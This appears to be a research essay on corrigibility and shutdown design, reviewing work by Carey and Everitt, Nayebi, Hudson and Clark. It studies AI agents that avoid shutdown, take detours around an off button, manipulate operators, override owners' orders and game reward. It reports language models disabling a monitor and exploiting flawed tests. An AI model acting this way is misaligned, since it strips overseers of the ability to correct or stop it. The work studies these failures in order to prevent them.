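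If her answers are reliable, the robot should ask when asking prevents more expected loss than it causes. Suppose each question causes a loss of 0.1, and there is a 1% chance that she wouldn't want a mug moved, in which case moving it would lose 5. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.05, so the robot should move the mug without asking. For an action with the same 1% chance of losing 50, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.5, so the robot should ask. The robot that moves the mug is incorrigible by the strict standard of the off-switch game, because it acts without giving her a chance to stop it, but it still stops if she tells it to.

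Asking about everything has another disadvantage when the human can't see why the robot has asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes an example where the AI knows whether its proposal is good, and some humans will intervene when it asks. If the AI asks only about bad proposals, those humans stop only bad ones. If it asks about all of them, they may stop the good ones too. Compared with selective asking, this loses

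(1 − q) · [b · (f + c_ov) + c_ask],

where q is the probability of a bad proposal, b is the share of humans who intervene, f is the value of a good proposal to them, and c_ov and c_ask are the costs of intervening and of asking. If q is 0.2, b is 0.3, f is 1, c_ov is 0.1 and c_ask is 0.05, the loss is about 0.30. The extra questions themselves account for only 0.04 of this, and most of the rest comes from stopping good proposals.

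It is also unclear what counts as one action. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post notes that "make paperclips" could be one step in a much larger plan to build and run a factory, or itself consist of many steps, such as bending a piece of wire. The human would have too much to judge if the robot asked about the factory, and would be asked far too often if it checked before each bend.

Freedman and Gleave suggest such failures may be mild. Their disobedient robots usually pause, gather more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the action that prompted the shutdown order. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how much is enough to prevent catastrophe. The robot in the 100-round game supports their view that these failures may be mild, since it abandons a and asks about b. A robot that doubts the human's answers may be less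 cautious. The hotel assistant, for example, would make the booking Alice had just refused.

In the comments, one of the authors says that some of the behaviours in the post may be nearly corrigible, but that it doesn't follow that optimal CIRL agents always or even often behave this way. The project's adviser doubts that strict corrigibility is achievable or even desirable, and would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. Rohin Shah had written about the benefits of assistance games over reward learning, in which a system first infers a reward function from human feedback and then maximises it. He didn't list better shutdown behaviour among those benefits because he expects the optimal policies under both approaches to tend to avoid shutdown.

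The adviser's preference and Shah's remark are compatible. Even if an agent avoided shutdown only when it was right to do so, the people it works for would need some way to know that.

### Telling a justified refusal from a mistaken one

A robot with a wrong posterior refuses orders by the same calculation as a robot with a correct one, and it may be just as confident. A car that mistakes a short adult for a child will refuse her request for manual driving as it would refuse a child's. It can't find the error by estimating how likely it is to be wrong, because that estimate comes from the same posterior.

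The agent can, however, compare its predictions with what people do. The gardening robot that thinks 90% of owners want trim hedges, and that owners misspeak a quarter of the time, should expect 30 "leave" orders from every 100 owners. In the district where only half of them want trim hedges, it would hear about 50. If its model were correct, it would hear 50 or more in fewer than one in ten thousand samples of 100 owners.

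This count would reveal a fault in the model, but it wouldn't show that the refusals were mistaken. The robot would also hear 50 "leave" orders if 90% of owners wanted trim hedges but all owners misspoke half the time. Their orders would then carry no information, so cutting the hedge would be the right choice.

Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of what the owners wanted that doesn't depend on the robot's interpretation of their orders. An inspector could visit ten owners whose "leave" orders the robot had overridden and show them pictures of both kinds of hedge. If the robot's beliefs are correct, about seven or eight of the ten should prefer the trim one. In the evenly divided district, only two or three would. An inspector who went with the majority would reach the wrong conclusion about 2% of the time, and the ten would split evenly another 6%. The robot shouldn't interpret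 the answers, since a faulty human model might lead it to dismiss them as it dismissed the orders.

An independent estimate of how often a person errs also limits how many refusals can be justified. Once a robot has learned the true θ, it refuses only the orders that are wrong. Suppose we test someone's orders and find that 10% are wrong, but her robot refuses 40% of all her orders. At most a quarter of those refusals can be correct, however good the robot's reasons appear to be.

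Some evidence concerns the situation rather than the person's preferences. A weight sensor in the driver's seat could help the car tell an adult from a child. The user in the file game could record how often legacy code fails when the AI runs it without asking. If the AI's beliefs are right, the code should fail about half the time. If it fails more than three-quarters of the time, the AI would do better not to run it at all.

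These checks work best before the robot has permission to refuse. It can obey for a trial period and record which orders it would have overridden, as Milli and colleagues' robot does for its first ten rounds. People can then review the record before a mistaken refusal does any harm. Even a good record provides little evidence about rare emergencies, when there may be no time to gather more. A small, verified shutdown module of the kind MIRI discusses wouldn't depend on such evidence, but a car with one would also stop if a child pressed the button by accident.

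## Designs meant to work when the posterior is wrong

Several proposals separate the agent's response to people from its estimate of what those people want, so that it still stops when its beliefs are badly wrong. These proposals accept some mistaken shutdowns as a result. Others still base the agent's actions on the estimate but try to make the agent less confident in it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

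Carey and Everitt define the target in terms of behaviour. In their shutdown problem, an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. They call the agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. Obedience: it shuts down with certainty if the human requests it, even in situations where she wouldn't normally do so.
2. Vigilance: its conduct leaves her willing and able to request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse on average, given what she can see.
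3. Caution: shutting it down is worth at least 0 on average, where 0 is an acceptable outcome.

Without the third condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Any shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected reward of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, she requests shutdown and the agent obeys, so she gets the reward from shutting down. Otherwise, she gets at least that much. Her expected reward is therefore no lower than the expected reward from shutting down, which is at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

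This proof doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. In Carey's game, the faulty agent meets all three conditions if it has a hard-coded shutdown response and no detour, because the operator knows θ and shutting down is worth 0. With the detour, the agent is no longer obedient, because the operator can't shut it down if it never reaches the button state.

The human's judgement has to be right instead. Carey and Everitt require the human to be vigilant with probability one, but the proof extends easily to occasional lapses. If, with probability v, she fails to stop the agent when she should, and each lapse loses at most M compared with shutting down, the guarantee falls by at most vM. If hotel customers would all lose 5 from a booking and wrongly approve it 2% of the time, vM is 0.1, which is exactly what the assistant loses on average if it asks and complies.

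When an obedient agent's beliefs are right, it loses the benefit of overriding mistaken requests, which was 0.32 per customer in the hotel example. Someone also has to supervise the agent constantly, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical.

Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm, which picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the three conditions. The guarantee holds whatever reward function the algorithm maximises. But vigilance and caution depend on what the human values, so an agent with a wrong belief about those values may think she is vigilant when she isn't. They point out that a designer who had her true utility function could simply maximise it. Existing methods might approximate vigilance and caution without it, for instance by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or by favouring actions with small, reversible effects.

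An agent can obey a shutdown instruction without knowing the human's values, but it must understand what shutting down involves. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing.

### When a CIRL agent shuts down as it should

CIRL is designed for a different property, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, given what the human can see, whether or not she asks it to. Carey and Everitt state in Proposition 18 that a CIRL agent has this property under four conditions.

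| Condition | Error that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The agent can tell from its observations exactly what the human wants | A wrong prior, a missing θ or a sign error leaves it unsure, or sure of the wrong thing |
| Its decision determines whether it shuts down | It confuses the shutdown action with another one, or has created a subagent that keeps running |
| The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better | She makes ordinary slips, like Alice's misleading answers about the hotel |
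| The agent knows what the human has observed | It has a wrong idea of what she noticed, as with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts |

If all four hold, the agent can predict whether a vigilant human would request shutdown. If it predicts that she would, it can infer that shutting down is at least as good as continuing, because she never makes a needless request. It could infer this even if she said nothing, provided it had learned what she wants in some other way.

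Carey and Everitt also give an example in which the outcome depends on the agent's model of the human. An operator has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the agent must pick the matching action. One type of operator reports the next number up if the agent manipulates her (with 0 following 2). Another type always reports accurately. A CIRL agent that considers the first type more probable manipulates the operator and then subtracts one from her report. If she is the second type, it subtracts one from an accurate report and picks the wrong action every time. Both types would have reported accurately if the agent had not manipulated them.

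### A small module that watches for shutdown commands

Carey proposes to protect shutdown from such errors with a separate module, small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system may then contain large mistakes in its reward function, prior or set of actions, as long as the module can override its actions. It must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

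The necessary size of that last incentive depends on what the agent believes. In Carey's game, the faulty agent with a hard-coded response takes the detour because it expects to lose up to 0.07 from an accidental shutdown. A bonus of 0.1 for taking the route with the button would outweigh that loss. The operator could then stop the agent, and her expected reward would return to 1.45.

But this bonus is large enough only because the faulty agent expects her to let it continue. If it expected her to shut it down half the time, the bonus would have to exceed 14. When the safe action was best, a bonus that large would let the sound agent earn more by going to the button and shutting down than by doing the work for a reward of 1. Programmers could therefore verify all of the module's code and still choose the wrong bonus.

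If the bonus is right and the agent's beliefs are too, the module loses only what mistaken shutdown commands lose.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi builds the incentive to defer into the agent's objective. His assistant has the same three options as the robot in the off-switch game and can also send messages. Its utility is a weighted sum of five scores. The first is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off without approval. The next three penalise changes to the human's access to the off switch, false statements, and side effects. The fifth is the task reward, which must lie between −B and B.

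Nayebi's Theorem 1 requires the weights α₁ to α₅ to decrease by large enough steps. The main condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

and there are similar conditions on α₃ and α₄. The best policy then always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects. It pursues the task only within those limits.

To test this on a wrong reward belief, take Carey's faulty agent, which thinks the risky action may be worth as much as 54. Let B be 54, let every side effect incur a penalty of 1, and let the weights be 219, 111, 110, 109 and 1. By Nayebi's proof, replacing an unapproved action with a request for approval raises the agent's utility by at least

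2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 438 − 220 − 109 − 108 = 1.

The agent therefore waits, even though its task reward has the wrong sign. If θ is 1, the operator refuses and the result is 0 instead of −50. The argument uses only the limit on the task reward, so it holds for any incorrect reward within that limit.

The deference score itself must be right. If a programmer reversed its sign, an agent with these weights would do best by never waiting. The human also has to use her veto well. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant meets all the single-round conditions for corrigibility, but the human still gets −2. Nayebi proves that the human gets at least 0 on average if she is vigilant and shutdown is safe in Carey and Everitt's sense.

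A wrong reward belief can make vigilance harder. When several truthful messages avoid side effects, the assistant picks the one that maximises its expected task reward, so the faulty agent would choose the truthful message most likely to get the risky action approved.

Nayebi's Theorem 2 allows for errors in the learned scores. It bounds the probability that the assistant acts or switches off without approval, lies or causes a side effect. The bound is proportional to the largest error in total utility, plus any shortfall in planning. The sign error can change the task reward by 104, which with the weights above gives a bound of about 970. This is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. Theorem 1 still covers this agent if the other scores are exact. Larger weights on the safety scores would tighten the bound for task errors but magnify any errors in the safety scores.

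The guarantee for many rounds is weaker. Nayebi notes that if the agent values a reward in the next round at least half as much as the same reward now, raising the deference weight can't satisfy the theorem's conditions, and he suggests capping rewards instead. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit only if the worst-case average task reward is at least B. Since the task reward can't exceed B, this average would have to equal B, and the formula would then allow no error.

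An assistant with correct beliefs has to ask as often as a faulty one, like the household robot that asks before moving each mug. In the file-deletion game, always asking loses an average of 0.75 compared with the best policy, unless the assistant can say which kind of code it has written.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation rewrites almost any goal so that the agent accepts changes to that goal, including shutdown, without requiring approval for each action. As in Hudson's grid-world example, the new reward for an action is what the agent predicts it would earn under the original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent chooses the action with the highest new reward and ignores later rewards, since the prediction already includes them.

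Suppose Carey's faulty agent has this new goal, with δ = 0.1. It values the risky action at 28 if it refuses shutdown and 28.1 if it accepts. It values the safe action at 1.1 at most, so it starts the risky action and stops when the operator tells it to. The agent always values accepting an update exactly δ more than refusing it, because both values include the same prediction, and any error in it from a wrong belief about θ or a wrong reward formula cancels out.

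Hudson's Theorem 3.1 states that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. Until the first request arrives, the agent also performs as well as it would under the original goal. The theorem assumes that the original goal places no value on preserving itself, that the agent can refuse updates without penalty, and that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. Another result covers shutdown requests that interrupt an action.

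When the agent's beliefs are right, the transformation therefore loses nothing until someone makes a request. After that, it loses whatever mistaken requests lose.

Hudson's design does not make the agent follow ordinary instructions. A gardening robot with a wrong prior would still cut the hedge after its owner told it not to, unless she sent a shutdown request or a new goal through the designated channel. She would have to notice the problem in time, and Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update.

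The agent may also resist people who use a different channel. Hudson trained agents in a grid world with two tiles that could shut them down. The agents were meant to accept shutdown from one tile, the designated channel, and disable the other. In the two test settings where a designated signal could arrive, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs. The signal had only a 90% chance of appearing, so these rates were close to the maximum. Agents trained in other ways accepted shutdown in less than 10% of runs.

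Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The prompt warned the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When it described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the change made them accept shutdown without correcting what they were trying to do. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but not that training would instil one.

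### Wider beliefs and slower learning

A designer can also let Bayesian inference control the agent but try to prevent false certainty, for example by widening the range of hypotheses. Suppose Carey's faulty agent gave a 1% probability to its formula having the wrong sign, and assumed that the operator picks an order at random 1% of the time. One order to take the safe action would raise the probability of a wrong sign to about 50%. The agent would then value the risky action at about −11, so it would obey. Any initial probability above about 0.5% would be enough, and repeated orders could make up for a smaller one.

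This works only if the programmers have thought of the mistake, and Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Considering more possibilities also gives the agent more ways to misinterpret an order, as Bobu and colleagues found with their robot arm.

Considering several human models has similar strengths and limits. The user who loved chocolate but asked for vanilla 60% of the time misled the ice-cream assistant because neither of its hypotheses described such a person. Suppose the assistant gives a 1% prior to a chocolate lover with this habit and splits the rest evenly between its original two hypotheses. After 12 requests for vanilla and 8 for chocolate, it considers the new hypothesis about 1,400 times as likely as the ordinary vanilla lover. But a vanilla lover who asked for vanilla 60% of the time would explain the requests equally well.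 If the assistant included that hypothesis too, the relative probability of the two would depend only on its prior. Combining models helps most when they predict different behaviour, as the literal and pedagogic models do in the block game.

If nobody can list the right hypotheses, the agent can learn less from each observation. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, show that ordinary Bayesian inference can keep making poor predictions when its model is wrong, even with more and more data. Their remedy, safe Bayes, reduces the influence of the evidence with a learning rate η, usually between 0 and 1:

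b(θ | o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ)^η.

At η = 1 this update is Bayes' theorem, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. Safe Bayes chooses the η that would have best predicted the data as they arrived.

For the ice-cream assistant, each request now changes the odds by a factor of 19^η instead of 19. The second column of the table shows the assistant's odds on vanilla after the 20 mixed requests, starting from even odds. The other columns show how many requests a real chocolate lover must make to overcome a wrong prior.

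| Learning rate η | False odds on vanilla after 20 mixed requests | Requests to overcome a 99% prior | Requests to overcome a 99.99% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130,321 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 361 to 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 to 1 | 16 | 32 |

Lowering η to 0.1 nearly eliminates the false confidence, but a chocolate lover facing the 99% prior now gets 15 unwanted bowls of vanilla instead of one. A designer who doesn't know whether the prior or the human model is wrong can't tell whether to raise or lower η. If both are right, slower learning only delays good decisions.

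Lower confidence doesn't always change what the assistant does, either. After the 20 mixed requests, it still considers vanilla more probable at every learning rate in the table, so it serves vanilla if both mistakes are equally bad. If refusing a genuine request were six times as bad as granting a mistaken one, an assistant with η at 0.1 would grant a request for chocolate at this point. But after 100 requests in the same proportions, its odds on vanilla would be 361 to 1 and it would refuse.

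Choosing η for predictive accuracy wouldn't help this user. Safe Bayes is designed to find the hypothesis that predicts best, and the vanilla lover predicts better than the assistant's other original hypothesis.

### Separate obedience or better value learning

Carey and Everitt's results give one reason to keep obedience separate from value learning. Suppose a chatbot manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what she says, because it has worked out when she really wants it to stop. This chatbot is shutdown aligned, but if she came to care only about whether it obeyed her, it would earn −1 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent does at least as well as shutting down after every such change in the human's values, as long as the human stays vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

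Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a correct goal doesn't protect human control once an agent treats the goal as settled. Such an agent doesn't expect a veto to teach it anything or correct its mistakes, so the possibility of a veto only lowers its expected success. A goal of promoting human welfare would stop it from destroying humanity, but might not stop it from manipulating the few people who hold the veto. If 10,000 people could overrule a system that served eight billion, their welfare would be about 1/800,000 of the total, counting everyone equally.

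Clark acknowledges disagreement about how often AI systems hold goals in this way. A CIRL agent whose posterior has converged could fit the description, whether on the right θ or the wrong one. But Clark accepts that an uncertain, well-calibrated agent prefers to defer to a rational human. This supports better value learning while the uncertainty lasts.

Making obedience separate from value learning also has disadvantages that a good value learner could avoid. Carey and Everitt note that users may make harmful requests, so designers may have to limit obedience. Hudson warns that whoever controls the update channel could redirect an agent from a socially beneficial goal to one that serves private interests.

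The choice depends partly on how likely a serious error is. In the hotel example, complying with Alice's answers loses 0.32 per customer if the prior is right, and saves 4.9 if every customer would actually lose 5. Complying is better if the chance of that error is above about 6%. If the booking would lose 1,000 instead of 5, the threshold falls to about 0.03%.

A defender of value learning could write that chance into the assistant's prior, and the assistant would comply without a separate rule. The two designs would begin to differ as evidence accumulated. If its model of humans were wrong, the assistant might treat customers' refusals as further support for its mistake, until it had no doubt left and therefore no reason to comply. A separate shutdown rule wouldn't weaken this way, as long as the assistant had nothing to gain by avoiding it and people still noticed when to use it.
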